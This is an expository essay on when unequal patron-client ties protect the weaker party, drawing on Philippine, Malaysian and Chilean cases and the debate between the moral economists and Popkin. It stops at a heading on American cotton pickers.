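# What makes highly unequal relationships stay protective for the weaker party

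## What a patron-client relationship is

A patron-client relationship is a lasting personal exchange between two people of unequal standing. The stronger one, the patron, provides land, protection, help or access to things he controls. The weaker one, the client, gives back labor, loyalty, votes or other support. Researchers have described these relationships in places as far apart as southern Spain, Mexico and the Philippines. In farming villages, the relationship is under the most strain when the harvest fails and the tenant's family runs out of food while the landlord still has a full storehouse.

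On one Philippine estate, a father and his son responded to that test in opposite ways. General Manuel Tinio owned more than 400 hectares at San Ricardo, on the rice plain of Central Luzon, and let them out in plots of two to four hectares. The political scientist Ben Kerkvliet, in *Peasant Society and Unrest Prior to the Huk Revolution in the Philippines* (1971), reconstructed the arrangement from interviews with older residents. After the harvest, landlord and tenant each took back their expenses and split the rest evenly. Nearly every tenant was in debt to Tinio, because few could make their rice last until the next harvest. He lent them milled rice without interest and kept lending when the crop failed, which happened fairly often. After Tinio died in 1924, his son Manolo, just back from an engineering degree at Cornell, continued the rations for a few years but had ended them by the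 early 1930s. Manolo thought lending without interest was unbusinesslike, and he had grown tired of the "long, sad faces" after each harvest, when tenants had paid their debts and had little left to carry home. If they needed loans, they could get them outside the estate.

What makes a person with that much power over others keep helping them at his own expense, and what makes him stop? The tenants largely pointed to the change of landlord. Kerkvliet accepts this only in part, because landlords across the region were cutting the same ties in the same years. There is also some reason to doubt the general's reputation. Kerkvliet's informants were looking back over forty years or more, from harder times, and several also said that the general had lost a government post over corruption. He also profited from his tenants. They cleared his land at almost no cost to him, worked for him unpaid when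 he asked, and repaid cash loans in rice valued at the low harvest price, so he could hold the rice and sell it later for more.

### Scott's definition

Most later writers start from the definition that political scientist James C. Scott gave in *Patron-Client Politics and Political Change in Southeast Asia* (1972). Scott described a largely "instrumental friendship" between two people. The one with higher social and economic status uses his own influence and resources to protect or benefit the other, who repays him with general support, including personal services. Scott derived three features from this definition: inequality, face-to-face contact, and open-ended obligations.

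San Ricardo under General Tinio shows all three features. The two sides were plainly unequal, so a tenant could never fully return what he received, and he owed Tinio much more than rice. Contact was personal because Tinio often came to the estate and visited tenants in their houses. Nobody had written down the obligations. Tinio paid for medical care and contributed at births, weddings and deaths. Tenants mended his bull-carts, repaired irrigation canals and helped around his house. Neither side could have listed in advance everything it might have to do for the other, which is part of what made the tie useful in a bad year, when a tenant's needs were hard to predict.

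The same features distinguish patronage from several things that resemble it, including pure coercion. Scott reasons that a landlord who could get everything he wanted by force or official command would not need to give anything back. Many patrons can use some force, so the difference is one of degree, but their giving is a sign that force alone is not enough.

A wage contract, by contrast, fixes in advance what each side owes, and the obligation ends with payment. Manolo Tinio moved his estate in this direction by having every tenant sign a written contract and posting armed guards to enforce it. Kerkvliet points out that written terms might have protected the tenants too, but the landlord drew them up and the tenants had no power to bargain.

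A patron gives from what he himself owns or controls, whereas a broker passes on what belongs to someone else. The same village notable can act as a broker when he persuades a government clerk to grant a permit and as a patron when he lends out his own field. A political boss is more like a patron than a broker is. As Scott uses the word, "boss" implies the most powerful man in his arena, whose hold over others rests on the rewards and punishments he can hand out more than on affection or social standing. A patron need not be the most powerful man in his arena, and his clients may feel real attachment to him.

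### Four alternatives to submission

Scott's explanation of why anyone would accept the lower place in such an arrangement comes from the sociologist Peter Blau, whose *Exchange and Power in Social Life* (1964) reworked a scheme from Richard Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations*. Blau gives a person who needs something four alternatives to obeying the person who controls it: he can offer a service the other wants badly enough to trade for, find another supplier, use force, or do without. If none of these is open to him, he has to comply, because the supplier can make further help depend on it.

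Blau ties the degree of dependence to the gap between what the present supplier provides and what the next best one would. A generous patron therefore has more power over his clients than a stingy one, because they have more to lose. An employer who cuts wages or hands out unpleasant work brings the job closer in value to the alternatives, which reduces his power over his workers. This holds only while there are alternatives. Blau also lists what a powerful person can do to block each way of escaping dependence, and San Ricardo illustrates fairly well what happens to clients as they lose those ways out.

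The first alternative is to offer a valued service in return. In the early 1900s the general had hundreds of hectares of uncleared land and brought in families from his other estates, and even former prisoners, to work it. The population of Talavera, the municipality around San Ricardo, then rose from 3,352 in 1903 to 20,442 in 1939. A tenant in the 1930s could work as hard as his father had, but if he refused the terms, another man would accept them. When the client's service loses its value to the patron, the client has nothing left to bargain with. In Blau's account, the powerful keep their advantage by staying indifferent to what subordinates can offer, either by getting it elsewhere or by making them compete to supply it.

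Other suppliers disappeared too. Earlier tenants could move to uncleared land or look for a landlord who offered better terms, and some landlords lent rice without interest. Kerkvliet found that by the 1930s and 1940s, tenants could choose only between landlords who wanted three sacks of unhusked rice back for each sack of milled rice and landlords who wanted four. A client who cannot leave cannot credibly threaten to, so the patron can worsen the terms without losing him. In Blau's scheme, clients usually lose their alternatives through monopoly, but in Central Luzon crowding and landlords' increasingly similar practices seem to have caused much of this loss without a single monopolist.

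A tenant acting alone can rarely use force, because force depends on numbers. This is why Blau counts discouraging coalitions and supporting law and order among the main defenses of the powerful. Until clients can act together, a patron who breaks his word has little to fear from them. The San Ricardo tenants had almost no organization when the rations ended, and unrest in the region did not peak until around 1948 to 1952.

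The remaining option is to do without. Blau observes that religious and political ideals can free people from dependence by making material wants matter less, but this can only go so far with food. The tenants called this option *pagtitiis lamang*, "simply enduring." They ate less meat, borrowed at rising rates, and gleaned fallen stalks that in earlier years had lain untouched for a week. People can hold out for better terms only if they can go without the good for at least a season.

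Blau adds that people come to expect a reward that arrives regularly and judge gains and losses against it, so stopping it works as a punishment. He therefore includes withholding regular rewards in his definition of power. By this reasoning, Manolo Tinio punished people when he stopped offering rations, even though they were only a free loan. A patron who helps reliably, year after year, gains the means to do serious harm by stopping.

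The scheme explains why the client complies but not why the patron provides. A client with no alternatives looks like someone a patron could safely neglect.

### Where such ties survive

Scott named three conditions under which patron-client ties form and last. First, there are marked inequalities of wealth, status and power that people accept as more or less legitimate. Second, impersonal guarantees of safety, property and livelihood, such as courts that work for the poor, are weak or missing. Third, kin and village cannot provide enough security by themselves. People have less need for a patron if they have reliable courts, a public pension or relatives who can support them.

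San Ricardo fits reasonably well. The older tenants remembered the general as a benefactor and protector, and did not think he exploited them. Homestead laws existed, but officials only sometimes administered them fairly, and many homesteaders lost their land to debt. Most tenants had migrated from other provinces. Relatives often helped, according to Kerkvliet, though presumably a drought that ruined one family's crop tended to ruin those of relatives nearby.

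Yet in the 1930s, when the patron's help stopped, the lack of outside guarantees and family help was at least as severe as it had been under the general. Scott's conditions are best read as explaining why poor people seek patrons and stay with them. Whether the patron then honors a subsistence guarantee, a promise that the client will not fall below the minimum needed to live, must depend on something more.

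### From landlords to votes

Most of the evidence on these ties comes from research in the Mediterranean, Latin America and Southeast Asia. In the Mediterranean, anthropologists studied Andalusian towns, Greek shepherds and the Italian countryside, and the subject at one point "came close to defining" the whole regional field, according to Naor Ben-Yehoyada's *Mediterraneanist anthropology* (2016). The patron and client in those studies typically came from different social strata, and the patron often stood as godparent to the client's child. Latin American research ranged from informal two-person contracts in a Mexican village to plantation life in northeastern Brazil; Strickon and Greenfield's *Structure and Process in Latin America* (1972) collected research from the late 1960s. In Southeast Asia, Scott and Carl Landé, a political scientist who studied the Philippines, traced how ties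 between villagers and notables built up into national political factions. According to Eisenstadt and Roniger's *Patron—Client Relations as a Model of Structuring Social Exchange* (1980), the topic had by then moved from marginal to central across the social sciences.

Later research focused more on elections and adopted the word clientelism, which covers the wider system of such exchanges, including the trade of public benefits for political support. Allen Hicken's *Clientelism* (2011), a review of this literature, identifies four elements that recur in its definitions. The first is a two-way personal tie, although a chain of brokers, each personally tied to the next, may now connect a national politician to a villager. The second, which Hicken finds in every definition, is that benefits are conditional: the politician helps those who support him, and the voter supports the one who helps.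 The third is hierarchy, which recent authors often leave out of the formal definition but still assume. The fourth is repetition. A vote and a promised job seldom change hands at the same moment, so one side has to trust the other, and people keep promises more readily when they expect to deal with each other again. Repeated dealings also let a politician learn who keeps a bargain, which matters a good deal where the ballot is secret.

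Repeated dealings let each side punish the other for cheating, but the patron has far more power to do so. A patron can ostracize a client or cut off his benefits, while a client acting alone, Hicken notes, generally cannot make a patron keep a commitment. Scholars therefore disagree about whether the client's participation is voluntary. Those who model clientelism as a mutually beneficial exchange say it is, since either side may leave. Others reply that a client can lose so much by leaving that his participation is not meaningfully voluntary.

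Repetition also distinguishes relational clientelism from vote buying. Simeon Nichter's *Votes for Survival* (2018) uses "relational clientelism" for exchange relationships that continue beyond election campaigns, whereas a vote buyer hands over cash or goods before an election and may never return. Recipients recognize the difference too. *Political Clientelism in Mexico* (2014) reserves the word "clientelism" for lasting, personal and affective ties, and describes a community whose members practice it openly as a legitimate way to solve everyday problems. *Clientelism from the Client's Perspective*, a meta-analysis of ethnographic studies, found that the exchanges fieldworkers described formed separate clusters for relational clientelism, vote buying and a collective type. Relational clientelism also persists outside the countryside. Experts whose answers Bliznakovski analyzed judged it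 the dominant form in six party systems of the Western Balkans.

Scholars still dispute the definition, and recent work has, if anything, moved further apart. Graham, Larreguy and Querubín (2026), in *Clientelism*, define clientelism as the exchange of votes or turnout for targeted material benefits, which would leave out General Tinio's rice altogether. Aris Trantidis, in a 2025 book also called *Clientelism*, keeps the political exchange but rejects the assumption that the patron is the stronger party. Under his definition, a media owner who gives a candidate weeks of favorable coverage and later collects a public contract is also a client, and may well be the stronger of the two. Simeon Newman (2025), in *Social Theory and the Sociology of Clientelism*, surveys these usages, complains that findings published under the one label often have little in common, and proposes a definition based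 on clients who ask for a superior. *Conceptualizing vote buying* ran regressions on data from Nigeria and Mexico and found that different definitions of vote buying, a narrower term, could lead to different conclusions.

Scott's older definition is more useful for studying when the powerful keep protecting the weak, because it picks out people who have come to rely on one particular person. The tenants at San Ricardo had been counting on the landlord's rice every year, whereas few people count on food from a party worker who hands out cash before an election and never comes back.

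## When an unequal exchange counts as protection

An unequal exchange protects the weaker party if it leaves them enough to live on in a bad year. A patron who honors this subsistence guarantee may still take a great deal in good years. General Tinio profited from his tenants in several ways, but they still remembered him as a protector, apparently mainly because he lent them rice when the harvest failed.

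### One bad harvest under three kinds of rent

Suppose a plot yields 100 baskets of rice in four years out of five and 50 in the fifth, and the tenant's family needs 40 baskets a year. The landlord might charge a fixed rent of 30, take half the crop, or take everything above 40.

| Landlord's claim | Tenant keeps, good year | Tenant keeps, bad year | Tenant's average | Landlord's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
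| Fixed rent of 30 | 70 | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| Half the crop | 50 | 25 | 45 | 45 |
| Everything above 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 50 |

Only the landlord who takes everything above 40 baskets keeps the tenant's family fed every year, although he takes the most of the three. His tenant keeps 20 fewer baskets a year on average than a tenant on fixed rent. The landlord who charges a fixed rent takes the least, but his tenant goes hungry in the fifth year. The half share is the most equal arrangement, but it also fails to keep the family fed every year.

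The tenant gives up much more than he gets for this insurance. Compared with the fixed rent, he gets 20 more baskets in the bad year, an average of 4 a year, but hands over 30 more in every good year, an average of 24 a year. A landlord who charged 30 in good years and cut the rent to 10 in the bad one would protect the family just as well and leave the tenant an average of 64. Students of patronage use the term "balance of exchange" for what the client receives compared with what he gives. This balance can be very poor even when the client is fully protected. It can also improve as he loses that protection, which would happen if the landlord who takes everything above 40 switched to the fixed rent.

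None of these landlords ever has to give anything away. When the harvest is 50 baskets, the protective landlord only has to take less than usual. If the harvest fell to 20, the family would still be 20 baskets short even if he waived the rent entirely, so he would have to make up the difference from his own storehouse. A landlord gives up much less if his guarantee covers only milder bad years.

San Ricardo combined a half share with loans. In the example, a family on a half share is 15 baskets short in the bad year. If the landlord lends them 15 without interest, they can repay him from the 10 baskets they have to spare in each good year and be out of debt after two harvests. If he wants 30 back, they need three good harvests, and they will still be in debt if another crop fails in that time. The interest on a loan can therefore determine whether it protects a family for long or only postpones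 the hunger.

### What is left after the patron's claims

James Scott and Ben Kerkvliet based a theory of legitimacy on this reasoning in *How Traditional Rural Patrons Lose Legitimacy* (1973), and Scott returned to it in *The Moral Economy of the Peasant* (1976). They argued that peasants judge a patron more by what they have left after meeting his claims than by how much he takes. When the subsistence guarantee weakens, so does his legitimacy, meaning his clients' belief that he has a right to his position. Writers who share this approach became known as moral economists.

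The theory starts from how close most peasants live to the minimum they need to survive. Summarizing the moral economists in *Subsistenzkrise und Rebellion*, Jörg Hartmann (1983) explains that peasants put safety first because a small drop below this minimum can ruin a household. They scatter their plots, plant several kinds of seed, and turn down a chance of profit if it even slightly raises the risk of falling short. They also prefer dues that rise and fall with the harvest, even if these cost more in the long run. The same concern gives the rich two duties. They must not cut into what the poor need to survive, and in times of hunger they must supply what is missing. In the example, the first duty applies to the harvest of 50 and the second to the harvest of 20.

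Under this ethic, a landlord is a legitimate patron to the extent that he protects his tenants against ruin in bad years, and he does not have to share his wealth. In *Community, Market and State*, a lecture on Asian villages, the agricultural economist Yujiro Hayami (1989) quotes Scott's formula that "all should have a place, a living, not that all should be equal."

If Scott and Kerkvliet are right, a landlord who moved from taking everything above 40 to a fixed rent of 30 would make his tenants richer on average but lose their respect at the next crop failure. This prediction is hard to check against real cases because the guarantee and the balance of exchange usually worsened together. Moral economists expected both to decline as populations grew, farming became more commercial, and states, including colonial ones, extended their reach. At San Ricardo, the free loans ended while other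 landlords were charging more for their loans. The tenants who turned against Manolo Tinio could have resented the loss of security, the higher price of rice, or both.

Hartmann, who closely follows their leading critic, remarks that the moral economists never fully explained what patrons want. They describe what clients expect and how clients react when a patron fails them. Those expectations and reactions give a patron a reason to provide only if losing his good name would harm him.

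### Popkin's objection

In *The Rational Peasant* (1979), a study of rural Vietnam, the political scientist Samuel Popkin argued that the moral economists took too kind a view of villages and patrons and too harsh a view of markets. Some of what they admired, he wrote, "may have existed only for lack of alternatives," as when sons stayed with their fathers because they could not survive elsewhere and observers praised them for filial piety.

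Popkin's peasants weigh each possible outcome by how likely they think it is and choose what they expect to be best for them. They want to raise their standard of living as well as defend it, so they invest, in their dealings with neighbors and patrons as much as in the market. Suppose the tenant in the example can plan ahead in this way. On the fixed rent, he has 30 baskets to spare after one good year and needs only 20 of them to get through a bad one. If he can store rice, he can insure himself and spend the rest on a buffalo or more land. On the guarantee, he never has anything to spare, so he stays dependent on the landlord. Only the guarantee prevents hunger if the rice rots, if a moneylender takes it, or if bad harvests come first or close together. Poor tenants do face these dangers, but their severity varies from place to place.

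The objection goes further than savings. Popkin argued that patrons who deal with a peasant in many ways at once are, in words Hartmann quotes, "monopolists, not paternalists." He also argued that the subsistence minimum varies with the economic system and is not fixed by custom. This damages the moral economists' case, because a landlord who cared nothing for his tenants but wanted them alive for the next planting would also take everything above 40 and then stop. His conduct would look exactly like a subsistence guarantee, so the moral economists would see a patron honoring an obligation even if, as Popkin holds, he had simply taken all he safely could.

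Villages provide no better protection in this account. As Hayami summarizes the argument, each household wants the others to pay for the common insurance, so peasants rely on their families or on small groups instead. According to a reader's notes on Popkin's second chapter (2010), everyone, including the poor, usually owed the same amount of tax. The better-off often kept the common land for themselves, and villages tended to shut out their poorest members in hard times rather than feed them. This counts heavily against the idea of a caring village but less against the idea of a protective patron, since a landlord with a full storehouse can feed his tenants without asking anyone else to contribute.

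In Popkin's account, peasants often want to be independent of landlords and may welcome the state and the open market as allies against them. They take up commercial farming because it offers new opportunities, and not only as a last resort when the old protections fail. Popkin found that peasant movements in Vietnam tried to remake the old institutions, not restore them, and that collective action had no clear relation to threats to subsistence. It depended instead on the risk to each participant. According to the same reader's notes, protest often came when the terms were improving for the tenant, nearly the opposite of what Scott and Kerkvliet's theory would suggest.

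Even a tenant who calculates perfectly may want the guarantee. Suppose he cannot store rice, and values each basket up to 40 at 1 and each basket beyond that at a smaller amount, *k*. The fixed rent is then worth 0.8 × (40 + 30*k*) + 0.2 × 20 to him, or 36 + 24*k*, while the guarantee is worth 40. He should choose the guarantee if *k* is less than one-sixth, that is, if a basket that keeps his family from hunger matters more than six times as much to him as a surplus basket. This seems easy to believe of a family near starvation. Popkin acknowledged that peasants avoid risk. He also granted that the moral economists did not think people in earlier times were less calculating, only that their institutions led self-interest to better results for the poor. The two sides disagree less about whether peasants calculate than about whether patrons really supplied the guarantee, and why.

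### Harvest shares and the market wage

Yujiro Hayami and Masao Kikuchi's *Asian Village Economy at the Crossroads* (1981) tested part of this with figures from rice villages. It asked whether customary harvest arrangements paid workers more than the market would, as one might expect if employers were helping the poor. *Toward a Theory of Induced Institutional Innovation* (Ruttan and Hayami, 1984) reprints the main calculation for a village in the Philippines.

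Under the old system there, *hunusan*, workers who helped harvest and thresh the crop received one-sixth of it. In the 1950s this may have been roughly what their labor was worth. Then irrigation allowed a second crop each year and farmers adopted new varieties, and the yearly yield rose from 2.5 metric tons per hectare in 1956 to 6.7 in 1976. The number of landless laborer households also rose, from 20 in 1966 to 54 in 1976. One-sixth of the crop had become generous pay, and more people were looking for work. By 1976, 83 percent of farmers had switched to a contract called *gama*, which kept the one-sixth share but reserved it for workers who had first weeded the field without pay.

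Hayami and Kikuchi counted the days of work on each hectare and priced them at the market wage, 8 pesos a day for weeding and 11 for harvesting. They then compared the total with the value of the workers' rice, at 1 peso per kilogram. They did this twice, using information from employers and then from the workers.

| Pesos per hectare | Employers' data | Workers' data |
|---|---|---|
| Harvesting at the market wage | 369.6 | 369.6 |
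| Weeding at the market wage | 167.2 | 146.4 |
| Both tasks at the market wage | 536.8 | 516.0 |
| Value of the one-sixth share | 504.0 | 549.0 |

For harvesting alone, the share was worth 36 to 49 percent more than the market wage. With the unpaid weeding included, it was worth about 6 percent less than the market wage on the employers' figures and about 6 percent more on the workers'. The share looked like a traditional favor to the poor but had become, in effect, ordinary pay. Hayami and Kikuchi reached a similar conclusion about harvest contracts in Java.

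Tenants in the Philippine village drove equally hard bargains with each other. A 1963 land reform law had given many of them low fixed rents, and by 1976 some were illegally subletting their plots, usually for half the crop and half the costs. In that year's wet season, leaseholders who farmed their own plots had a surplus of 410 kilograms per hectare after all costs, while subtenants fell 13 kilograms short of breaking even. Much as Popkin would have predicted, people whom the law protected from high rents were charging their poorer neighbors about all that the land produced beyond other costs.

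Ruttan and Hayami do not think the poor necessarily lost by this. Subletting gave landless laborers a way to become farmers, and if harvest pay had stayed far above the market wage, employers might have bought threshing machines and hired fewer people.

### The moral-economy reply

A defender of Scott could accept all of these figures but object that the table compares average pay with the average wage, while a subsistence guarantee concerns what happens to a family when the crop fails or someone falls ill. Whether a patron normally pays the market wage or well above it doesn't show whether he would feed his workers through a drought. A sixth of the crop is no guarantee in itself, since workers receive half as much rice when the harvest falls by half.

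The change in the contract also supports the moral economists to some extent. If custom had no force, farmers could have cut the share to an eighth or a ninth, but they kept it at a sixth and required weeding as well. Ruttan and Hayami describe the fixed share as a rigid custom that employers had to find a way around. Hayami (1998) adds that villagers on small farms closed the gap between pay and productivity with an arrangement that suited their norms, while large estates, which could not draw on those norms, ended up with a worse result. Custom did not stop employers from reducing workers' pay for each day's work, but it limited how they could do so. *Gama* also closed the harvest to anyone who had not weeded. For a family that had lost its other income, the chance to join any neighbor's harvest may have been the most valuable part of the old system, which a comparison of wages leaves out.

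If pay follows the market, workers' security depends on what their labor will fetch. Kikuchi and Hayami (1982), in *New Rice Technology and Income Distribution*, compared two villages in West Java over the 1970s. In one, where population was pressing on the land and farming methods had hardly changed, the daily wage for preparing fields fell from the equivalent of 9.5 kilograms of unhusked rice to 8.5. Farmers' income per hectare rose by about a quarter, while hired workers' income per hectare rose by only 4 percent. In the other village, irrigation and new varieties raised the demand for labor, and the wage rose by 46 percent despite heavy immigration. These results show why a laborer might want a promise of help that does not depend on the wage, though they are not evidence of what employers did for hungry families.

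### What evidence would separate the two views

Much of the evidence fits both sides. Hayami, who agreed with Popkin that peasants are as self-interested as any capitalist, thought that a "wise egoist" in a close-knit village would imitate a benevolent patron because his neighbors would punish him if he didn't. If so, researchers can infer almost nothing about a patron's motives from his good behavior in ordinary years. The balance of exchange is also hard to measure, because landlord and tenant trade land, credit, labor, gifts and favors over many years and settle up only in the long run. A researcher who looks only at the rent will miss most of what passes between them.

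The land reform is a poor test of Popkin's account against Scott's because the rent it set was so low. It let tenants replace a share of the crop with a fixed rent, and between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s the land under share tenancy in Hayami and Kikuchi's village fell from 70 percent to 30. Popkin's peasants would make that switch, and it seems Scott's should have refused. But the law set the rent at a quarter of the average yield over the previous three years. In the example, that is at most 25 baskets, which leaves the tenant 75 in a good year and at least 25 in the bad one, compared with 50 and 25 under a half share. Even a tenant who cared only about the bad year had no reason to refuse, unless the landlord would stop lending to him. A better test would need a rent that left tenants better off on average but worse off when the crop failed. If the moral economists are right, the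 tenants nearest the minimum should turn it down.

The timing of protest is more informative, and it seems to favor Popkin. Unrest in the region around San Ricardo did not peak until well over a decade after the rations ended. If losing the guarantee were enough to cause revolt, the revolt should have come sooner. A moral economist can plausibly answer that tenants withdrew their respect at once but rebelled only when they could organize. But then legitimacy explains only the tenants' grievance, and the revolt needs another explanation. David Feeny's *The Moral or the Rational Peasant* tested both approaches against the economic history of Southeast Asia and also concluded that the moral economists' arguments needed qualifying.

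The best evidence on patrons would be a landlord's loan book from a year of crop failure. Popkin's monopolist would lend to young families whose labor he wanted next season but refuse widows and men too old to plow. A patron who felt bound by the subsistence ethic would lend to them too, even knowing they could not repay. Hayami's wise egoist might do the same if the village was watching, so the most useful evidence would be loans that nobody else was likely to hear about. General Tinio's loans in bad years fit either view, since he still needed his tenants to clear his land.

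## How much the patron needs the client

General Tinio needed people to clear his land, while his son could choose among many families looking for a plot. The general may have been generous mainly because labor was scarce. If so, a patron's willingness to help in a bad year depends on what he would lose if the client left or starved.

A patron's need for a client is what he would still lose if the client's service ended and he replaced it as best he could. This can differ greatly from what the client contributes. A landlord whose tenants bring in his whole harvest hardly needs them if he could hire a machine for the same money. A landlord may also need tenants as a group without needing any one of them. San Ricardo would have been worthless to the Tinios if every family had left, but if a single family had left in the 1930s, another would soon have taken its plot. Patrons usually abandon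 clients one household at a time, withdrawing help that the household still depends on, so it matters most to a hungry family whether the patron needs that family in particular.

### One patron, many clients

James Scott pointed out that a client depends on one patron, while the patron depends only a little on each of many clients. Going by the size of its plots, San Ricardo had room for 100 to 200 tenants. The tenants each supplied 1 percent or less of General Tinio's rent but depended on him for most of their protection against hunger. If a tenant quarreled with Tinio, the tenant could lose his living, while Tinio would lose at most 1 percent of a year's rent.

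The imbalance is smaller where people are scarce. Much of precolonial Southeast Asia had more good land than people to farm it. Land brought a leader little without farmers, and his strength in war depended on how many men he could call up. Leaders therefore competed for followers, and often fought more to capture people than to take territory. If a chief let his people go hungry, he could lose them to a rival. Each follower was still only a small part of the total, but he was hard to replace because most other people already had a leader.

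A leader who badly needs people can feed them, but he can also hold them by force. Debt bondage and slavery were common in the region even though these leaders were short of people. Needing clients gives a patron a reason to keep them alive and nearby, but he has a reason to treat them well only if they can get away.

### When relief pays

A simple calculation shows how need can produce help without any kindness. Suppose the crop fails and it would cost the patron 30 baskets of rice to see a client through. If he pays, the client will give him service worth 10 baskets a year from next year on. If he refuses, the client leaves and the service ends. The patron counts a gain next year at 0.9 of the same gain today, the year after at 0.81, and so on. The future service is then worth

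10 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 10 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90.

The patron gives up 30 baskets to keep service worth 90, so he helps. If a machine now does most of the client's work and the client's service is worth only 2 baskets a year, the same calculation gives 18, which is less than the 30 he would give up, so he no longer gains by helping. He would break even if the service were worth about 3.3 baskets a year.

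The client can also lose his protection even if he works as hard and produces as much as ever. If the patron can find an equally good replacement for 5 baskets, he loses only 5 by refusing to help, instead of 90. Such replacements are easier to find in a crowded district. Skill helps protect the client, because a newcomer who doesn't know the fields is less useful at first. If the patron also lost three years of service by changing tenants, his total loss would be just over 29 baskets, still slightly less than he would give in relief. If he lost a fourth year, he would do better to help.

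| Situation | What refusing costs the patron | Does relief at 30 pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Service worth 10 a year, no replacement | 90 | Yes |
| Machine cuts the service to 2 a year | 18 | No |
| Service worth 10, replacement costs 5 | 5 | No |
| Patron counts next year's gains at 0.7, not 0.9 | 23 | No |
| Crop fails one year in five, patron helps each time | 36 | Yes |
| Crop fails one year in four, patron helps each time | 22.5 | No |

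A landlord who is deep in debt or about to sell his estate might value the future as little as the one in the fourth row. In the last two rows, the crop can fail more than once. If it fails one year in five, the patron spends an average of 6 baskets a year on future relief, which leaves him 4 of the 10. If it fails one year in four, he keeps only 2.5, and he does better to let the client go the first time the crop fails. On these numbers, a patron would not keep the guarantee where harvests fail most often, which is also where people need it most.

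The calculation leaves out affection, a sense of duty, what the neighbors might do, and the other clients, who may be watching. Suppose 100 tenants see the landlord turn away a hungry family, trust him less, and each do half a basket less work a year. He would lose 450 baskets, far more than the relief would have taken, even if he could replace the family for nothing. His need for the group would then protect each member. But this requires that the other tenants can work less without losing their plots, and by the 1930s the tenants at San Ricardo could not.

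Finally, a client too old or ill to work again is worth nothing in this calculation, so a patron who keeps feeding him must have some other reason.

### Combine harvesters in a Malaysian village

Scott saw combine harvesters take over work that farmers had hired poor households to do in Sedaka, the Malaysian rice village he described in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985). In the book's chapter *Hegemony and Consciousness*, he recounts that the poor tried to stop the combines and failed. Afterward they told him that protesting made no difference.

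Their failure is what one would expect from the calculation. Refusing to harvest gives workers leverage only while the farmer has no other way to bring in his crop. Once he can hire a combine, a strike mostly costs the strikers their wages.

The poor of Sedaka adapted to the machines, but Scott warns against taking this for approval. The smallholders never brought up land reform, because neither political party nor any official had ever proposed it. When Scott raised it, almost all of them were enthusiastic. They often suggested that 10 *relong* of rice land, a little under three hectares, would be enough for a well-off family to live on comfortably. In daily life they hoped for something more modest, a tenancy on reasonable terms. People who depend on the powerful have to flatter and defer to them, so Scott looks for their real opinions where the powerful are not listening. By the same reasoning,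 the quiet at San Ricardo after the rations ended need not mean the tenants accepted the change.

It is harder to say how much of the workers' defeat in Sedaka came from employers no longer needing them. Workers who compete for a few jobs may fail to act together even when their employer depends on them. The village was also divided between supporters and opponents of the ruling party, and Scott found that poor men in the opposition spoke differently among themselves. Political division, as well as machinery, may have weakened the workers. These causes are difficult to separate with only one village and no comparison.

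### The secret ballot in Chile

Chile provides a cleaner test, because a law removed only one of the services that landlords got from their clients. Large estates housed permanent workers called *inquilinos*, who often inherited their place from their parents. They farmed for the landlord and voted as he told them. Until 1958 each party issued its own ballot paper, and a voter had to ask for the one he wanted, so it was easy to find out how he had voted.

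*Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2008) draws on historians to describe how landlords used this. Only literate people could register to vote, so landlords taught their workers to sign their names. On election day they went to the polls together. An inquilino who disobeyed risked expulsion from the estate, and most inquilino families seem to have preferred life there to life among migrant laborers or in the nitrate fields of the northern desert.

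In Baland and Robinson's model, a landlord can get his workers' votes cheaply because he already pays them a premium to work hard. He cannot watch each worker in the field, so he offers more than the worker could earn elsewhere and dismisses him if his plot does badly. Since the worker does not want to lose this premium, the landlord can also threaten to withdraw it over politics. Controlling the vote is profitable for him whenever the premium is worth more to the worker than the satisfaction of voting for his own party. A political party can therefore buy votes more cheaply from a landlord than from voters one by one.

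On May 31, 1958, a Chilean law introduced a single official ballot that listed every party. Baland and Robinson compared congressional elections before and after the law in 246 of the country's 295 municipalities, which they split at the median ratio of inquilinos to registered voters. In the half with the higher ratio, the share of the right-wing parties, which landowners traditionally supported, fell from 49.1 percent in 1957 to 18.8 percent in 1965. In the other half, it fell from 32.1 percent to 15.9 percent. In Colchagua, a province of large estates, it fell from 70.2 percent to 22.5 percent.

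The right lost heavily everywhere, so the ballot cannot have been the only cause. The Christian Democrats, a reforming party founded in 1957, won the presidency in 1964 and took many rural votes. The better evidence for the ballot's effect is that the right lost an extra 14 percentage points where inquilinos were numerous. The link between inquilinos and right-wing voting was about equally strong in 1949, 1953 and 1957, weakened in 1961 and was gone by 1965. The result also held when Baland and Robinson used counts of inquilinos from 1935, which later elections could not have affected. But they had no record of how individual inquilinos voted, and they had to make assumptions about how many had registered.

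In *The Political Value of Land*, Baland and Robinson (2011) argue that the price of a farm partly reflected the value of those votes to a landlord, since whoever bought an estate also gained control of the votes on it. They collected 1,117 newspaper advertisements for farms of more than 50 hectares, from August 1956 to December 1960. The average asking price per hectare, adjusted for inflation, fell by 39 percent in provinces with an above-average share of inquilinos and by 20 percent in the rest. Allowing for farm size, province and trends over time, they estimate that control of votes had made up about 25 percent of the value of the land. The abstract of their 2012 article, which Bellemare quotes in *Land and Politics*, gives a fall of about 26 percent for the areas where these patron-client ties predominated.

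They checked this against what parties had paid for votes in the cities around 1915. Adjusted for inflation and the size of the electorate, control of one person's vote in all future elections was worth 34 to 141 months of a farm worker's minimum pay. At those prices, the inquilinos' votes on a large Central Valley farm would have made up 4 to 13 percent of the farm's value, or 7 to 26 percent if the landlord also controlled their spouses' votes. These figures are rough because they assume that a rural vote in 1957 was worth what an urban one had been forty years earlier. If they are roughly right, the votes alone could have justified a landlord giving inquilinos a good deal of relief in a bad year.

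Land prices might have fallen for other reasons. Baland and Robinson think it unlikely that buyers expected a left-wing government to break up the estates, because a conservative won the presidency in 1958, the stock market rose slightly afterward, and no law allowed expropriation for size alone until 1967. They are less sure that inflation played no part. Chileans had held land to protect their savings, and some may have sold when inflation eased after 1958. This might explain part of the difference between provinces, if savers in Santiago had preferred nearby farms, where inquilinos were also common.

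Neither study measured what landlords gave their tenants after the reform. In theory, that depends on whether landlords had been paying extra for votes. If the premium for hard work was already large enough to secure the vote, a landlord had no reason to cut it, because he still wanted the work, but he had less reason to employ so many people. If he had been paying something extra for the vote, he would stop. Inquilinos fell from 12.4 percent of the farm labor force in 1955 to 7.6 percent in 1965, which fits the theory, but a national decline over ten years could have many causes. It seems fairly safe to say that the secret ballot made inquilinos less valuable to their landlords by giving them back control of their votes.

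### Cotton pickers in the American South

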